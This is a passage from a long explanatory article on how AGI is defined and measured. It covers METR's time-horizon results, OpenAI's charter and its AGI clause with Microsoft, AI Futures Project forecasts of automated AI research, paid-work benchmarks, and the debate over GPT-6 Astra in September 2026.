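An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so 4 = (137 / 25)^β = 5.48^β. Taking logarithms gives β = log 4 / log 5.48, or about 0.815. Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of success fall by about 43%. The same equation then gives the horizon for any other success rate.

| Success rate | Odds of success | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 12.5 hours |
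| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | just under 4 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | half a minute |

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio between four and six for the models they tested. According to this curve, GPT-5 would be right 95% of the time only on tasks lasting a few minutes.

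METR published only the 50% and 80% figures, and there are good reasons to distrust the rest. Measuring a 99% horizon would take a very large number of short, nearly error-free tasks. If one task in 50 had a fault that made it impossible, no system could score 99%. The curve's shape is also doubtful for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. GPT-5's calculated 90% horizon of nine minutes falls in that range, so it could easily be several times too long or too short. At the other extreme, the curve gives GPT-5 a 3% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month, although METR's longest task took about 30 hours.

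A model with a 50% success rate may reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail others. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a second try would raise the success rate to 75%. With the pattern METR found, even unlimited attempts would leave about a third of the tasks undone.

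How useful a 50% success rate is depends on how long it takes to check the AI's work compared with doing the task yourself. In a small trial on METR's own software, its maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to grade an AI's solution, but could fix some of the problems themselves in five. At 50% reliability, they would have to check about two attempts for each success, so checking would take about seven minutes, longer than fixing those problems themselves. The same amount of checking would be well worth it for a task that takes a day.

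### From two seconds to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a revised set of 228 tasks, on which the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Cotra (2026) discusses the next big jump, by Claude Opus 4.6, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The latest results, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

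| Model | 50% horizon | Margin of error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | Not given | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours | METR |
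| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| Best public models (November 2026) | Up to 27 hours | Not given | Kinniment and colleagues |

The 27 hours are working hours, so they equal a little over three working days. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a work week, which is a generous reading of METR's figure.

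The margins of error grow with the horizons because there are few very long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The harder tasks in the November update partly address this problem, but they also mean that the 27-hour figure and the earlier ones come from different tests. Changing the tasks can matter a good deal. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the January set than on the original.

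That makes it hard to say exactly how fast the horizon is growing. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The January set gave a shorter doubling time, 89 days, for models released since 2024. Both are much shorter than the seven-month average since 2019, so growth has very probably sped up, but the difference between the two recent figures could easily come from the choice of tasks and models.

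Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too low. The November result is close to that forecast, though it was again measured on different tasks.

### Software tasks with clear answers

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading, partly because nearly all the tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, such as self-driving and operating a computer, often with less reliable data. Horizons in those fields also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work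 to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model might manage days of programming but only minutes of some other job.

The tasks are also unusually tidy. A program can score them, the instructions are complete, the surroundings rarely change, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above eight, while writing a good research paper would score at least nine. For tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness cut the success rate by about eight percentage points.

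Models improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which is some reason to think the trend carries over to real work even if the specific time horizons don't. But the messiest tasks in the set were still tidier than most research, and the researchers chose their 16 messiness factors partly because they expected those factors to make tasks harder for models.

The November update added open-ended work. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. They do worse where the work depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can easily train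 a model by trial and error when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but not when it takes months to learn whether a research idea was good.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger on real work. Naam used a general index of benchmark scores to extrapolate METR's trend, and estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's data on its own research and 177 times Google's figure, which implies that the companies' figures were about 12 and nine minutes.

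Part of the gap comes from Naam's extrapolation. METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon, and if the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, it would be roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. That is still more than 20 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, whereas METR made sure a person could do each of its original tasks. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that an AI can have a long horizon on tidy tasks and a short one on everyday research.

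### Whose hours count

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues compared how long tasks on a piece of METR's software took its maintainers and outside contractors. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Overall, the contractors took between five and 18 times as long, mostly because they didn't know the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' shorter times would.

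METR therefore describes its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If the same ratio held today, a 27-hour horizon would equal 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work for someone who already knew the project. The range is rough because the trial covered only a handful of repairs. This difference in speed might explain some of the gap that Naam found, if OpenAI and Google measured their tasks by how long their own experienced staff would take.

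METR also leaves out failed human attempts. On many of its longest tasks, people failed more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their human testers in the same way as for AI and got only about 1.5 hours, even though the testers were paid to spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers think this figure is misleadingly low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to something easier.

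In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such choices matter. Taking failed attempts into account made the AI horizons 28% to 47% longer. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same.

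This protection fails if the errors are larger for short tasks than for long ones. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs with estimated times. The easiest repairs were estimated to take about four minutes, but contractors averaged about 33 minutes on the four they tried. Weaker models can do only the easy repairs, so their horizons came out far too short, and progress looked faster than it was. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. ErnestScribbler warns of a possible bias in the opposite direction. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

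Measuring a task by how long it takes an expert also leaves out the years the expert spent training. A commenter on Ngo's proposal pointed out that a chess grandmaster needs only a second to find a move that would beat GPT-4, and that a leading string theorist can quickly answer questions that no AI could. The commenter suggested comparing AI with someone who knows only what appears many times on the internet. Ngo replied that most human knowledge is online, so such examples have to be cherry-picked. His reply is more convincing for general professional work than for research, where the most valuable knowledge is often what nobody has written down yet.

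### Are long projects just many short ones?

METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it up. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has been tried.

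Ngo's scale stops at a year because he thinks longer projects can almost always be divided into parts that can be done without knowing everything about the whole. He thinks this is true even of proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took much longer than a year. If he is right, an AI that could do a year's work could do nearly anything by dividing it into parts.

Several commenters disagreed. One noted that learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes more than a year, and that people will always need to learn jobs that don't exist yet. Another had helped design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. After a month or two of puzzling over it, this engineer could immediately list the consequences of using a weaker laser, even though the question had never come up. Because one person had built up this understanding, a different person could not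 have taken over each morning from a page of notes.

The engineer thought that language models would never be able to invent such a device without new kinds of algorithm, but might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book easily, which would also take a person a month. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise predict. He also doubted that an early AI summary would be as good as one an expert had spent a month on.

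METR's results allow a rough test of the simplest version of the idea, in which a long task is a chain of equally risky steps and failing any step fails the task. To finish a 27-hour task half the time, an AI would need a 97.5% success rate on each one-hour step. For a month of work (167 hours), it would need 99.6%. In this model, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. METR found it was between a quarter and a sixth, so success falls more gradually with task length than it would in a simple chain. For a 16-hour task, GPT-5's fitted curve gives a 17% chance of success, while the chain model gives less than 1%.

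One explanation is that some long tasks are easier for AI than others of the same length. Another is that agents can notice a mistake and repair it. Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts and found that in 12 of GPT-4's 31, the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with only two of 32 for OpenAI's later o1 model. Recovering from mistakes matters much more in a task that lasts a day than in one that lasts a few seconds. This suggests that longer horizons depend partly on abilities that short tasks barely test, though an AI might still learn those abilities from tasks of moderate length. One of Ngo's commenters expected this and predicted that the horizon would grow faster and faster as a result. The doubling time has since shortened, as the prediction implies, but other changes in how companies train their models could have had the same effect.

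### What horizon would mark strong AGI?

METR doesn't set a time horizon that would count as AGI. Kwa and colleagues point out that a true AGI would have an infinite horizon, because no task that experts can do would be too long for it. Such a system could still be no better than those experts. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to become steeper than exponential before such a system could be built.

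They also discuss a lower threshold of one month, or 167 working hours, because new employees often start to become useful after about that long. The 27-hour horizon is less than three doublings below that. Ngo's strongest grade, a year of work, is about 2,000 hours, or a little over six doublings away. Superintelligence is further still, since Ngo usually thinks of it as a system that could outperform all eight billion people working together for a year.

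But a horizon of 2,000 hours on METR's tasks would not be enough to make a system a 1-year AGI. It would show that the system succeeds about half the time on well-defined software projects, whereas Ngo requires it to beat most experts at most kinds of mental work, including work that depends on judgement. A model that could write an operating system but couldn't tell which experiments were useful would not qualify.

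Testing for Ngo's highest grade would also be slow, because someone would have to pay experts to spend a year on each task to see how well they do. At the pace METR reported in November, AI's time horizon would grow about tenfold in that year.

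## Defining AGI by the work it can do

METR's time horizons come almost entirely from software tasks. Other definitions of AGI are based on how much of the economy's work AI could take over, much like the employment test Nilsson proposed in 2005.

### OpenAI's charter

The best-known definition of this kind comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI released the charter in April 2018 (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018).

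"Most" could mean most jobs, most hours or the work that earns most of the wages. Suppose 40 of 100 workers do desk jobs for $100,000 a year and the other 60 do physical jobs for $40,000, and AI outperforms people at all the desk jobs and none of the physical ones. It outperforms people at 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for $4 million of the $6.4 million in wages, or 62.5%. The system would be AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to jobs.

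The economic value of a task also changes as machines improve. When a machine does a task very cheaply, people pay less for it, and it makes up a smaller share of the economy. An AI could outperform people at most of the paid work of 2018 while people still do most of the paid work of 2035, some of it in jobs that don't exist yet. A usable test would need a list of work from a fixed date.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI more loosely than the company's charter does, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. A system that gave brilliant answers but couldn't manage a project might meet this definition but not the charter's.

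In the charter, OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to forecast AGI, which is harder than recognising it.

### Five stages

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a scale with five stages.

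| Stage | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Innovators | Help with invention |
| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of a whole organisation |

OpenAI told employees that it was at the first stage and close to the second. The stages describe kinds of activity but don't specify a success rate or a share of tasks, so AI can reach a later stage in some fields before it is dependable at an earlier one. Huxiu reports that an internal OpenAI model solved ten open mathematical problems, one of them open since 1999, which surely counts as helping with invention. But when an AI ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself, it fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without scrutiny and lost $62,000 in four months.

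### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on how OpenAI used the term "AGI". Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Huxiu describes a clause in their agreement under which Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology as soon as OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. The reasoning was that AGI would be too important for one company to own, but the contract never clearly defined the term.

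OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a second trigger in 2023, based on whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Willison (2026) quotes a term from that agreement that let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

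On 27 February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. On 27 April they replaced the arrangement with one under which reaching AGI does not change what either company owes the other. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, the payments remain at 20% of revenue, up to an undisclosed cap, and are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

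The original clause gave OpenAI a conflict of interest because it let the company decide whether it had achieved AGI. At a 20% share, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $2 billion for every $10 billion in revenue, and it would keep that money if a verdict of AGI ended the payments. The panel reduced this conflict, but its members would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant, knowing how much money depended on their interpretation.

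The profit test is much easier to audit, but it doesn't measure what an AI can do. A company could earn $100 billion by selling a limited product to a billion people, while a company with a true AGI might earn very little if several competitors had one too. Fixed dates avoid both problems because they don't depend on AI's abilities. Huxiu does not infer a motive for the change, since companies revise contracts for many commercial reasons. Still, two companies with strong incentives and the legal resources to define AGI precisely removed it from their deal.

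### Milestones in automating AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on the work done at companies that develop AI. If AI takes over that work, it could speed up its own improvement, and other abilities might follow quickly. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out five milestones. "Research taste" here means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

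| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can do all of an AI company's coding, replacing its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Can do all AI research, with research taste equal to the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Leads the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks |
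| Artificial superintelligence | Leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all mental tasks |

TED-AI is close to strong AGI as defined in this reference, except that it doesn't require physical tasks. A SAR could be much narrower, since it only has to be outstanding at AI research.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This turns an abstract comparison into a choice that managers can think about, but it sets a lower bar than AI fully replacing the engineers. Suppose AI alone produces as much good code as 20 teams the size of the company's own engineering team, and AI and the engineers together produce as much as 25. The company would much rather lose its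 engineers than its AI, but laying them off would still reduce its output by a fifth.

### How the forecasters get from coding speed to a date

The group first predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons. Forecasters had to guess what horizon would correspond to full automation and whether each doubling would come faster than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that changing only the assumed rate at which doublings speed up could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049.

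By August 2026 the forecasters preferred a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains the simplest version. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

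Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows what happens when one of his estimates changes.

| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
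| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

These dates span less than two years, compared with 21 years for the disputed setting in the older model. The new weakness is the starting figure, because nobody knows how much AI speeds up engineers. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic's staff may well overestimate how much AI helps.

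### Why the dates moved to 2027

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

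Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The forecasters tried several ways to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
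| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend AI company staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

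All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A SAR can do all AI research, including the coding, so the forecast implies an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. These forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. Several of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate studies would be.

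Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but thinks the forecasters read too much into METR's findings. One objection concerns the order of the milestones. The AI Futures model treats TED-AI as a further product of AI research, while many people with later forecasts expect a lack of data from other kinds of work to delay TED-AI. METR's report covered one company's research, so it provides no evidence for either view.

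Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier used a figure of seven times to explain the acceleration METR found, but later calculated that, if this figure were right, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. The calculation assumes that making each researcher seven times as fast is roughly equal to having 49 (7²) times as many researchers, because one fast worker avoids the delays of dividing up a job.

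OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same arithmetic, this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times (the square root of 1/0.6). This is evidence that people give much smaller figures when they have to say what they would give up. But the figure covers only the improvement since GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the total effect of AI must be larger.

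Extra computing power for experiments may also explain part of the acceleration, a possibility METR had not ruled out. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers would let them run more experiments, and cites a model in which doubling the growth of that computing power makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the two in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. Unlike Tadepalli, he expects a SAR to lead quickly to AI that can do all digital work. Much of the disagreement over 2027 is therefore about what happens after AI research is automated, and measuring AI companies' current progress cannot settle that.

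### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Amodei's description, whose main requirements are that the AI:

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields;
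- can use text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, as a person working remotely can;
- can work for hours, days or weeks on a task by itself, asking for clarification when it needs to;
- can run as millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to 100 times as fast as a person.

Amodei's summary is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The description is vivid but hard to check. The last requirement depends on how many chips a company owns as well as how capable its model is.

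Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried in late 2025 to make Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI testable. In his version, powerful AI could do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote scientific work at almost any given company, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He was judging what AI could do, so it wouldn't count against the AI if regulation prevented this automation or computing power was too scarce to automate every such job at once. If AI obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027, he would consider the prediction false. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

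Greenblatt also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to work out what should happen before then. He compressed the timeline of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, to 60% of its length.

| Date | Engineering tasks AI usually completes | Speed-up for research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | A day of an engineer's work | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times |
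| September 2026 | Many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | Not given |
| February 2027 | Virtually all AI research | Not given |

To compare METR's results with this timeline, Greenblatt halved METR's time horizons, because he expected AI to do worse on ordinary tasks inside an AI company. Halving the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 gives 13.5 hours, slightly more than the timeline required for March. The real delay is probably shorter than eight months, because METR's figure covers public models and the companies' internal models are stronger. Progress has still been faster than Greenblatt expected, since the trend he relied on pointed to a 16-hour horizon by the end of 2026.

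### Testing AI on paid work

Forecasts of automation are only indirect evidence of what AI can do. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested this more directly by giving AI work that people had been paid to do. OpenAI released one of them, GDPval, in September. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including lawyer, nurse and mechanical engineer, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. A typical task supplies some files and asks for a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, they judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional on 47.6% of tasks. GPT-5.2 reached about 71% in December 2025. OpenAI published no GDPval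 score for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, architectural plans, games and data analysis, which took them about 29 hours on average. Human judges compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Newer agents are very probably much better, but the contrast with GDPval's first results is still informative because both benchmarks first tested AI systems from the same few months.

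The length and completeness of the work explain much of the gap. GDPval's tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, and models received clear instructions and all the files they needed. The freelance projects were about four times as long and often required several files that had to work together. A client may reject a whole animation because one scene is broken. An AI with an independent 70% chance of doing each part of a ten-part project well enough would get all ten right 2.8% of the time.

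The two benchmarks also cover different occupations. GDPval consists more of documents and calculations, which suit language models, while the Remote Labor Index includes many visual and audio projects, where models were weaker. Neither includes physical work. A high GDPval score shows that AI can do many well-defined office tasks, but not that it can do the jobs those tasks came from. A low Remote Labor Index score can also mislead, because an AI that finishes 80% of every project could be very useful to a freelancer and still score zero.

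Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue against choosing tasks by their share of GDP or from a standard list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can make good use of the best models, so their benchmark covers 11 areas, including chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government, property and insurance. The best model scored 12%. Choosing fields this way makes sense for tracking the most advanced models but is wrong for the charter's definition, because a system that did "most" work would have to handle insurance claims as well as chip design.

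### The 2023 survey

Small changes in wording can matter even more when researchers only imagine the work. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median date for when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The median date for when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers was 2116.

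An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date researchers gave for all occupations should therefore be no later than their date for all tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues told researchers in both questions to think about feasibility rather than adoption, so adoption doesn't explain the gap. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers considered several particular ones, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated, and a vivid example of a difficult job may make full automation seem further off. Researchers also gave different answers depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a certain year or for the year when it would reach a certain probability, an effect that AI Futures Project calls huge.

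The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates AI agents that could do a day's work. But newer forecasts also vary with the definition. The LEAP panel, using the demanding definition described earlier, gave a median date of 2050, while the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The two groups also disagree about AI itself, so the definitions can explain only part of that gap.

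### Ability and actual use

One way to apply a work-based definition is to count the work AI actually does, but that count depends on much besides ability. A hospital may not be allowed to let AI prescribe drugs, a bank may take years to replace its software, and a model that could do a job may cost more than the person who does it now.

It is hard to infer what AI can do from employment figures. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. It also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Neither result shows which tasks AI can do. A company may hire more people because AI has made each of them more productive, or because it was growing anyway and could afford to buy AI.

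Revenue has similar problems. In December 2025, the leading AI companies were together earning about $20 billion a year, and that figure was growing 4.1-fold annually. The AI Futures Project calculated that this trend would bring revenue to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives the method some weight but acknowledges that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

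Defenders of work-based measures can reply that people care about AGI largely because of its effects. A system that could replace most workers but never did would matter much less to them than one that did. Actual use also exposes failures that tests miss. A model might write excellent answers about rent and staffing and still run a shop as badly as the AI in San Francisco. Use also seems to follow ability to some extent. OpenAI's economists found that weekly requests to its most advanced models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, and linked gains on benchmarks to faster growth in use, according to Newsroom America. They studied their own company's customers, and technical departments led the increase, so the link may be weaker elsewhere.

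Actual use is the better measure for a government planning unemployment benefits, but it is a poor warning of danger. A company could have a system capable of automating AI research or helping to build a weapon, well before any effect appeared in employment figures. This is a good reason to define the AGI threshold by what a system could do and to track its use separately, as Greenblatt does for powerful AI.

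The gap between what AI can do and what it is used for should be smallest inside AI companies. They own the models, need nobody's permission to use them for coding, and have strong reasons to do so. But their computing power is limited, and researchers have to divide it between running AI assistants and testing the ideas those assistants produce.

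## GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within a week, some prominent people had declared that AGI had arrived and others had rejected the claim. The critics accepted most of the published results, so much of the disagreement was about what level of capability should count as AGI.

### The declarations and the reply

At a press briefing for the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to the technology writer M. G. Siegler, who relays a report from The New Stack, someone asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

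Brockman was more definite in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Brockman's reason was computer use, which Fortune (2026) reports he sees as a possible start of the AGI era. Programmers used to write a separate connector for each piece of software they wanted an AI to operate, a bottleneck Brockman complained about in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. A model that can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard can try almost any program made for people. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists OpenAI's examples, which include laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. This is a good argument that Astra is more general than a chatbot, but Brockman gave no test for how well the model has to do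 the work.

On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Fortune (2026) reports that he credited Astra and said OpenAI had trained it on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting a post that put the number at 300,000. He also promised 400,000 more chips. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

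It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, and in September he gave no standard for judging AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in March he had judged it by whether it could build a billion-dollar company, and TechSpot reports that he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does, since he sells the chips, but that is only a reason to check the claim carefully. The missing definition is more serious because nobody can check the claim without one.

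### Setting Astra against the proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society tried to fill the gap by comparing Astra with tests researchers had proposed over the years. Its evidence varied a good deal.

For some tests, it had results from Astra itself. The best known were the ARC-AGI-3 scores, which came from ARC Prize rather than OpenAI.

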